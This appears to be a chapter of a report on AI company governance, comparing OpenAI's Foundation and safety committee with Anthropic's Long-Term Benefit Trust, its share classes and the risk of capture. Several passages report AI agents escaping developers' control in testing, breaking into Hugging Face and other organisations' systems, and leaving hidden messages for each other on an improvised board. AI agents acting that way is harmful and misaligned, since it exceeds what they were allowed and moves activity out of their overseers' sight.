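Many AI companies say that they work for humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes such statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can enforce that claim through the charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Most of these beneficiaries have never voted in Delaware, where the attorney general is elected, and many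 have not been born.

Both attorneys general defended the 2025 deal as a good result for the public. Bonta said he had secured concessions that protected charitable assets and ensured that OpenAI would prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Even Not For Private Gain, which considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, called the deal a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It said the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before, since they now had specific promises to check and a right to regular meetings.

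On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

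The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information. If that is true, the SSC's few part-time directors may also struggle to get the facts they need to oversee the company, since even a state with subpoena powers had difficulty getting facts from it.

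OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including independent reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

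The case may not test the restructuring agreement, because Bonta is using California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a company not controlled by a charity. A court could decide the case without asking whether the directors considered only the mission or whether the SSC did its job.

Each defendant faces a possible penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents as a single violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Bonta's other requests could matter much more. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops its models and to make it give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

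The lawsuit puts the Foundation in an awkward position because it is responsible for protecting humanity's interests at OpenAI and is now a defendant alongside the company it oversees. The complaint includes a sentence from Christiano's statement about the "meaningful risk" of losing control and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

### The outcome of *Musk v. Altman*

The jury's verdict against Musk left the new structure in place. In September the Foundation still held its Class N shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

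The verdict does not establish that OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general. Musk was a private plaintiff with his own claims, and the memorandum states that its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other lawsuits. His defeat leaves the two attorneys general as the main people who can hold the Foundation to its mission. The trial was more useful for the evidence it produced about the Foundation's record. Without it, the public would probably not know about the two delays or how Taylor describes the nonprofit's role.

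### What a stock market listing might change

OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner. Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's powers when the company's shares start trading. The powers last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. But nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board, and investors might pay more for shares in a company that a charity doesn't control. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm publicly that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a listing.

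After a listing, OpenAI's shares could also fall within minutes if the SSC halted an important model, and employees and pension savers would see how much they had lost. The directors would have a good legal answer, because they must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters. They might still find it harder to halt a model than when OpenAI's value changed only every few months, with each new round of investment.

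The process could help the Foundation in one way, because OpenAI might have to explain the SSC's powers more fully than it has so far. Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the main risks to buyers, and a committee that can stop OpenAI from selling its best product is an obvious risk. Investors who bought shares after reading that explanation could hardly claim that a halt had surprised them, and neither could the first investors, who signed beneath the purple box.

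## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI went public. Its guardian body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The trustees can't halt a model, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, but they elect most of the board, which can. When Anthropic went public, its seven co-founders gained a majority in most other shareholder votes. The co-founders can apparently also overrule the trustees if the employees agree.

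### A shareholder with no profits to protect

Anthropic included an early version of the Trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", in its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company first had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It announced the finished Trust in 2023.

Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to externalities, the side effects of a business on people who have no contract with it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they pay or receive, but the general public has no contract through which to charge Anthropic for the risks of a dangerous model. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be larger than any before. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, only its shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. It therefore wanted a shareholder who had these powers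 and would not gain from higher profits.

Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the Trust, which can use them to elect and remove a set number of directors. When Anthropic set up the Trust, the shares also carried a very small claim on the company's money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the Trust's lawyers. Under the terms of the listing, they no longer carry that claim.

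The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It shares Anthropic's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This standard is looser than OpenAI's rule for safety decisions, which allows only the mission to be considered.

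Like other purpose trusts, the LTBT needs an enforcer. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, quotes the lawyers as naming the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These enforcers might well sue trustees who damaged the business without good reason, but they would have much less interest in suing trustees who were too easy on it. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can go to court on behalf of the public.

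### How the trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Each trustee serves for one year, and the trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic said in a later announcement that the trustees do this "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation is weaker than a veto, but it lets managers comment on the people who will help oversee them.

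One-year terms make it easy for the trustees to replace a colleague who neglects the work. But a trustee who takes an unpopular position needs the others' support for reappointment within months. The Welsh commissioner for future generations serves a single seven-year term and so doesn't face reappointment.

In October 2026, none of the trustees was also a director of Anthropic, so they could dismiss the company's directors without losing board seats of their own. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, also sat on the board of the company the foundation controls.

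### Advance notice, but no veto

The company must tell the trustees in advance about certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger loops, gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring most of the company's shares. The trustees can't forbid either, but they would have time to ask their directors to vote against it.

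The trustees can stop a company decision only through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. Some press reports have made their powers sound more direct. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes a trust that can stop company decisions.

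The trustees' power to choose directors is better suited to slow problems, such as a chief executive who repeatedly puts speed before safety, than to urgent ones. If the trustees learned on a Monday that managers would release a worrying model on Friday, they could urge their four directors to demand a delay. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but they would need to find replacements willing to join the board during a dispute and able to understand the issue by Friday. Anthropic seems to have intended the Trust for slower problems. It expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary business and make sure the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first.

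### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The Trust gained the right to elect its four directors in stages, as time passed and as the company raised money, and it was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic phased them in so that it could correct an experimental design along the way. It also thought that young companies work best with simple governance and need more checks as their effects on society grow. At the same time, it gave its newer investors a seat of their own on the board.

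The trustees were slow to use their right to appoint directors. The first director they are known to have appointed, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. The announcement, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, introduced him as co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined later. On 14 April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Their appointees then held four of the seven seats, about a year before the deadline.

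Kreps resigned in May, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest, and the trustees still had not replaced him on 7 October. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan), two elected by holders of common shares (the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei) and one elected by investors (Yasmin Razavi). The Trust's directors had therefore held a working majority for only a few weeks before Kreps's resignation reduced them to half the board.

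Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June and spent the next months preparing it, including the new voting share for its founders. For at least most of that time, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others. They may have supported the plan anyway, since the founders' share also shields the company from outside investors.

Anthropic's trustees could fill their vacant seat themselves, whereas Israel relied on politicians to fill its vacant commissioner's post. The trustees may have struggled to recruit someone suitable because Anthropic now competes with or sells to much of the business world, so many experienced executives would have a conflict of interest. But they could have appointed someone less prominent while they kept looking.

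### From AI safety to economics and physics

The first trustees were:

- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity that runs health programmes in poor countries
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
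- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement

By late October 2026 only Shah remained. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three newer trustees. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and advises the government on national security.

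The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice with expertise in law and international affairs, had earlier been a trustee but was no longer on the Trust by then. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, days before the company published its prospectus.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems right, because none of the four trustees in office in October had made a career in AI safety. The prospectus describes a body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the four covered the last three fields well. Only one of the original five trustees, Christiano, was a technical safety researcher, so the change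 in expertise is smaller than it may look. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trustees' main task is to choose directors, so they may not need to be safety researchers. People who have run large institutions are probably better than most researchers at judging character and independence. Bernanke had to make unpopular decisions during a financial crisis while investors watched closely. Stubbs has reviewed secret technical work for a government.

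The lack of a specialist matters more when the trustees give advice. If managers tell them that a model's safeguards are good enough, someone has to know which questions to ask. The trustees can consult outside experts, but those experts don't vote on who becomes a director. The trustees had an easy way to solve this problem because they could fill the empty seat with a safety researcher.

### Five kinds of share

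Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which beat SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press calculation that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

The public could buy only one of five kinds of share. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus from October, and Vonk's summary of the documents after the sale describe them as follows:

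| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
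| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |

General votes are votes on matters that go to all shareholders, such as a merger. The founders' 50.1 per cent applies to these votes and not to the election of the Trust's four directors, so the two figures can't meaningfully be added together. The Trust has no say in a shareholder vote on a merger.

Class F is a single share. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 per cent. According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares won't usually affect a result "regardless of how they vote". Because the founders control most of the votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its rules on independent directors.

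A majority of the seven founders decides how the Class F shares vote, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs at least three of the others to agree with him. If the founders can't form a majority, Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and the public then decides the result.

Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. Vonk notes that this could take five years or thirty. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now elect. The Trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left.

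Investors also lost the seat that Razavi held, which existed so that they could choose a director. After the listing, the founders elect all three directors whom the Trust doesn't elect.

### Four against three

The Trust's majority on a full board is the smallest possible, at four directors of seven. If those four want to delay a model and the three on the founders' side don't, the board delays it. If one of the four changes sides, the model goes ahead by the same margin.

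With one Trust seat empty, the same dispute ends in a 3–3 tie. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei could therefore have voted for release and then broken the tie. In Germany, the chair's casting vote gives shareholders the same advantage. If the listed company has kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, one vacancy, absence or abstention among the Trust's four directors is enough to turn a majority for the Trust into one for the managers.

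Without a tie-break, a tied proposal normally fails, so the result would depend on what the directors were voting on. If managers needed the board's approval to release the model, a tie would stop the release. If they didn't, the directors who wanted a delay would have to propose one, and a tie would defeat that proposal. A rule requiring the board's approval for certain releases could therefore protect the public even when one of the Trust's seats was empty.

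A vote to dismiss Amodei would be different, since his conflict of interest would be obvious and he could not break the tie. The Trust's four directors could dismiss him 4–3 on a full board. Three of them could not if he and the other two directors voted against it. OpenAI's three outside directors were in the same position in 2023 until Sutskever joined them.

The trustees can improve these odds by filling an empty seat themselves or replacing a director who votes against what they think is right. The founders can do the same with their three directors but not with the other four. The Trust therefore has much more power over the board than any shareholder group that has to win an election every year.

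### Who can overrule the trustees

From the start, Anthropic has allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 it called this a "failsafe" and expected most changes to come from an agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats.

The company justified the failsafe by saying that nobody gets a structure like this right at the first attempt. The Trust's lawyers added that it protects shareholders against the trustees. Both reasons are fair, since a group that elects its own members could become incompetent or pursue strange ideas. However, the failsafe would also allow the trustees to be overridden when they were right and shareholders stood to lose a lot of money.

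The 85 per cent figure discussed before the listing comes from an older charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways of changing that charter's provisions on the Trust. One required 85 per cent of the general votes, excluding the Trust's own. The other required separate majorities from different groups, including half of the shares from the company's first investment round and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares, which investors mostly hold. Fortune (2026) still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

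The charter changed in September 2026. According to the blogger loops, the new version gave shareholders no way to override the trustees. It allowed the Trust's special share to become an ordinary one, but only with the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of share. Loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The prospectus followed in October. After reading it, Mowshowitz reported that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Class E seems to exist partly for this purpose. It gives employees a vote on only a few matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections", and these may well include the Trust's powers. The 85 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the listed company. Even if such a rule still applied, nobody could meet it without the founders, because everyone else has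 only 49.9 per cent of the general votes.

The new arrangement protects the trustees from outside investors much better than the old one. A hedge fund that bought a tenth of Anthropic could not win a campaign to abolish the Trust, because the founders could always outvote the fund. But the people who can now overrule the trustees, including the chief executive, work at the company the trustees are supposed to watch.

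The founders apparently can't remove the Trust without employees' support, which makes the employees a real check on them. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to help. But they would also be voting on a colleague's model and on the value of their own shares. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests they might vote against the Trust, since even a requirement for a very large majority of employees would not have saved OpenAI's directors.

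Anthropic's employees could vote and keep their jobs, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees have less reason to make that threat, because an employee who joins a rival loses the Class E shares, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Delaware law also gives the Trust a defence, because a company's board must generally approve a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it. Four directors loyal to the Trust could refuse to put forward a change that took away its seats. This defence would fail if one of the four seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie, or if an override in the trust agreement did not need the board.

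### What the trustees are known to have done

The directors are the clearest evidence of the trustees' influence. Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Kreps all came from large businesses, and none was known mainly for work on AI safety. The trustees seem to have wanted people who could challenge a chief executive about how to run a company. A board like this may be better at noticing weak financial controls or poor hiring than at noticing a flaw in a safety test.

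The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. Anthropic has consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities in its models. They have also received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Managers write these reports, but receiving them before a release gives the trustees a chance to object in time. Axon's advisers had no such chance before the company announced Taser drones for schools.

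It is much harder to find out how often the company has changed its plans on the trustees' advice, because that advice is private and leaves little evidence, as with Shoham's work behind the scenes in the Knesset.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law and sharing the benefits of AI with everyone. The company's assessment is followed by about two pages of commentary from the Trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei promises to publish a report every year and writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

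A regular commentary could become useful to Anthropic's trustees, because a critical one would embarrass the company, and an unusually short or missing one would make people ask why. The commentary would be more credible if the company promised not to edit it, as Faith In Nature does with its guardian's reply.

### An agreement kept secret until the listing

For three years, critics of the Trust could not read the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that the missing details might decide whether the Trust had any power. Such a body is meant to act against people with enormous sums at stake, which is hard even with a good agreement. A badly drafted one could leave the trustees helpless even if nobody intended it.

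The post showed that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the agreement's strength, not that the agreement was weak. That reliance was a serious problem for a body meant to represent them. The override was the most important example. Anthropic had announced that a large enough majority could remove the Trust's powers, but outsiders could not judge how safe the Trust was without knowing how large the majority had to be or who would vote.

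The complaint continued into October 2026, when Bilanz called the Trust opaque. The blogger loops also pointed out that the charter referred to a separate voting agreement, which the company had not published and which could in theory oblige the trustees to appoint particular directors. No direct evidence supported this suspicion, and the company could have answered it most easily by publishing the agreement.

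Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October as an exhibit to its prospectus, along with an agreement among the founders. Rijo lists both among the 33 exhibits. The complaint about secrecy is therefore much weaker. The timing is less encouraging, because people who might one day be harmed by a model had waited three years for the document, and Anthropic released it when it was selling shares and investors needed it.

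### Should the founders have so much power?

Anthropic has a reasonable case for giving its founders control. A listed company normally has to worry about shareholders who want higher profits soon, some of whom may try to replace the board. Anthropic's founders never have to win those shareholders over. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, they promised to keep advertising out of Claude because ads would create pressure to make people use it more. They also reserved the right to develop AI more slowly for safety, even if that hurts the business. Their example was a model the company had held back because it was too good at hacking.

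The founders have also each promised to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg notes that Class F would let them keep the deciding vote even if they gave away 98 per cent. Amodei can also vote some shares he doesn't own, because two charities have permanently given him the right to vote theirs.

The promise reduces the founders' financial interest in the company but does not remove it. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A founder who gave away 80 per cent would still have about $4 billion. If halting a model made the share price fall by a tenth, that founder would lose $400 million, while a trustee would lose nothing. The founders may care a great deal about safety, but this difference is the reason for having trustees.

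Vonk objects more broadly that a dozen people now decide what happens to a system that millions rely on. Since ordinary shareholders cannot change anything, he thinks only governments are left to provide oversight. This underrates the trustees and founders as checks on each other. The Trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors on a full board, and the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust. But both groups are small and know each other, and neither has to answer to the public.

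A paper that Fortune covered in June, before the founders' share became public, rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but acknowledged that investors could end the Trust. The comparison is less clear now. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, since they hold no company posts or shares, but OpenAI's Foundation has the stronger legal position because its safety committee can halt a model directly and shareholders can't abolish the Foundation's powers without its consent.

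Mowshowitz also thought that the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to sound normal, but the trustees would have been in a stronger position if the prospectus had prepared investors for large losses as bluntly as OpenAI did in 2019. People who bought Anthropic's shares learned that they would have almost no say in the company, but many may still expect its founders to protect the share price.

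## How guardian bodies come to depend on the managers they oversee

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company and hold no jobs there, but much of what they know about its models comes from its managers. Nearly every guardian body has some tie like this to the people it oversees. In time, such ties can lead to what social scientists call capture, in which the body comes to serve those people instead of the absent parties it exists to protect.

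### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard and the customers hardly notice. Politicians supply the rule in return for votes and money. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits American states set for trucks, which the railways had reason to want as low as possible.

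The unborn are in an even weaker position than the customers in Stigler's theory of regulation, who can at least find out what a rule costs them and complain. A company that creates its own guardian body also doesn't have to lobby anyone, because it writes the body's rules itself.

The theory makes it easy to mistake agreement for capture, though. A regulator may side with a company because the company is right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that researchers often inferred capture from weak evidence. Their test requires a clear account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry intended and worked for this shift.

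Few of the corporate cases clearly pass. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, executives and investors openly worked to replace the directors, but people still disagree about whether this harmed humanity. Google abolished its council before the company could capture it. Axon put one of its own executives in charge of the council that replaced its ethics board, which looks bad, but nobody can show what a more independent council would have advised.

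The strict test is the right one for accusing particular people, but it requires records that guardian bodies rarely publish, so a captured body could easily go undetected. An easier question for anyone designing such a body is how much it depends on the managers. Dependence makes capture much easier, though it is not the same thing, and it is often visible in the founding documents.

### Who chooses, who pays and who informs

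| Guardian | Who chooses the members | Who supplies staff and money | Main source of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge in an English trust case | The state | The state | Lawyers for the family and trustees |
| German worker directors | Employees | The company | Managers, and their own workplaces |
| Welsh commissioner | Welsh ministers | Public funds | The public bodies under review |
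| Axon's first ethics board | Axon at first, then existing members too | Axon | Axon |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, then Meta and the co-chairs | A trust that Meta funds | Meta and its users |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The Foundation and the company | The company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Current trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Anthropic, on request | Anthropic |

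The judge is the most independent of these, since no family can appoint, pay or promote a judge, but hears mainly from lawyers who want the court to approve the change. All the others, including the worker directors, whom managers cannot choose, rely heavily on the organisations they oversee for information. Changing who elects a guardian body therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Candidates who won't cause trouble

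Managers can influence a guardian body before it first meets by choosing its first members. Avoiding people with a record of saying no is enough, even if the managers pick no friends. If the members then elect their own successors, they will probably look for people like themselves, so the first selection can shape the body for decades.

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Trust write in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its trustees must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive when choosing a new trustee. Trustees who want to stay on good terms with the managers may drop a candidate the chief executive dislikes. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

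### What managers report

Managers can leave a problem out of a report, mention it only after the decision, or bury it in hundreds of pages. Anthropic's trustees have a fairly strong formal right to information. They may request anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, and the company may refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work whose burden would clearly outweigh its benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply, and the trustees can ask only about things they have some reason to suspect.

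A committee that hears only what managers consider important will share their blind spots, even when nobody is hiding anything. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving messages for each other on an improvised message board. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff did not recognize the significance of this at the time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

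### Borrowed staff and lawyers

A guardian body with no staff has to ask the company to investigate itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no publicly known staff of its own, may be in this position.

A guardian body needs its own lawyer as much as it needs analysts, because a company's lawyer owes loyalty to the company and can't advise the body on how to oppose it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. The 2025 agreements require directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's to attend yearly training on their duties to each. This training can teach directors to recognise a conflict, but it doesn't replace legal advice on when the Foundation should use its legal rights against the company.

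### Customers, careers and empty seats

Members may also want something from the company for themselves, and that hope can influence them even if managers offer nothing. A director of the OpenAI Foundation whose own business buys OpenAI's services has a reason to keep OpenAI's managers happy even if nobody mentions the contract. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", referring to the Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board.

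An empty seat weakens a guardian body even if no one is dismissed, as happened with Israel's commissioner for future generations. Anthropic's Trust has places for five trustees, but Kahn's account of its vacancies implies that it had only three from August 2026 until Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during that period. If three trustees decide by majority, two people can choose most of the company's board. The trustees fill their own vacancies, so the delay is not evidence that managers held up appointments. Still, three part-time trustees will probably rely on the company's staff more than five would.

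Managers can also ask for new rules, and a dependent body may agree to them. Until Anthropic's trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, they and the company's directors could together amend the arrangement without the shareholders' approval. An amendment is hard to refuse when the people asking for it also explain why the company needs it.

OpenAI's rules may not be final either. If the company's structure makes a stock market listing difficult, a specialist quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The Foundation's board, which largely overlaps with the company's, would then have to decide whether to defend its own powers.

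### Directors appointed after the chief executive

Guardian bodies are too few and too new for anyone to measure how these ties affect them. But there are thousands of ordinary company boards, and finance researchers have long suspected that their directors are loyal to whoever brought them in.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested this by measuring "co-option", the proportion of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. If six of ten directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 0.6. Shareholders formally elect every director, but chief executives often have considerable influence over who stands.

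The study used large, medium and small American companies in three stock indices from 1996 to 2010, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2015). The average board had ten members and a co-option of 0.47, meaning that nearly half the directors had joined under the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

Chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results where co-option was higher. Their pay was also higher, but not correspondingly more dependent on performance, and their companies invested more.

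Stock exchanges usually count a director as independent if, roughly, he or she has no job at the company and no important business with it. Coles and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting only the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. It was a better predictor than the ordinary measure of how closely a board supervised its chief executive. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2024) describes growing interest in co-option among academics and practitioners for the same reason. A guardian body's members could therefore pass every formal test of independence and still go easy on the managers who helped choose them.

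Newer work is mixed. In a working paper, *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024) found that companies whose boards were more co-opted kept more cash, and took this as a sign that managers were serving themselves at shareholders' expense. Co-opted boards go with both more investment and more cash, possibly because the directors let the chief executive decide what to do with the money.

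*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors, those who joined under the current chief executive, to more innovation. The link was weaker for co-opted directors as a whole and varied with how the researchers measured it. Directors who trust a chief executive may be more patient with projects that fail at first. Shareholders can gain a lot from that patience, but people outside the company who would bear part of the harm from such projects have less reason to welcome it.

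None of this research assigned directors to companies at random. Successful chief executives tend to stay longer, so they have time to appoint more directors, and their success gives the board less reason to dismiss them. Researchers can adjust for this, but probably not completely.

The measure also works badly at a company that a founder still runs. It counts directors by when they arrived, which is only a rough way to find out who chose them. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic from the start, so no director joined before he took charge, yet the trustees choose four of the seven directors. Since it is already known who chooses Anthropic's directors, the measure adds little there, and it is harder to find out how much influence the managers have over the trustees.

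### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

In January 2026 the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Anthropic (2026) said he would leave the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme at Stanford University.

Cuéllar took over the research centre that month. In August he gave up both Stanford posts to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). He now leads the company's policy work and its dealings with governments, and reports to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. He had been a trustee for little more than six months when he took the job.

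The move shows that a trustee can go straight to a senior job under the managers the Trust is supposed to check. When Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors and noted that they hold no equity, but a ban on shares doesn't remove the prospect of a salary. The other trustees have now seen a colleague take such a job, and the prospect of doing the same could affect their behaviour even if it never affected his.

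Cuéllar's job at Anthropic is not evidence that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the Trust made a decision that moved away from the public interest, and that the company used the job to bring it about. No such decision is publicly known. His plans at Stanford also make it unlikely that he joined the Trust hoping to work for the company.

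A plain explanation for the appointment is that Anthropic's relations with the American government were badly strained and Cuéllar had worked in three presidential administrations. He may also have thought he could do more good inside the company than as one of five trustees.

A trustee who is negotiating for a job should not be judging his future employers. In announcing the move, Anthropic didn't say when the job talks began or whether the trustee withdrew from the Trust's business during them.

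It also doesn't mention a cooling-off period, a compulsory wait between overseeing an organisation and working for it. If the Trust required one, it was too short to delay him noticeably or didn't apply to him.

Rules that discourage overseers from moving straight into jobs at the organizations they oversee are common in other fields. In the United States, a senior examiner with continuing responsibility for a bank must generally wait a year before accepting a paid job there. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

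If Anthropic's trustees had to wait a year before taking a job at the company, it would lose an occasional good recruit and the public would lose very little. Trustees should also have to report any job talks at once and stay out of decisions until the talks end. The wait need not apply to trustees who join other guardian bodies. Paul Christiano, an early trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the prospect of a post like that gives a trustee no reason to please Anthropic's managers.

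### Outside appointments, own staff and longer terms

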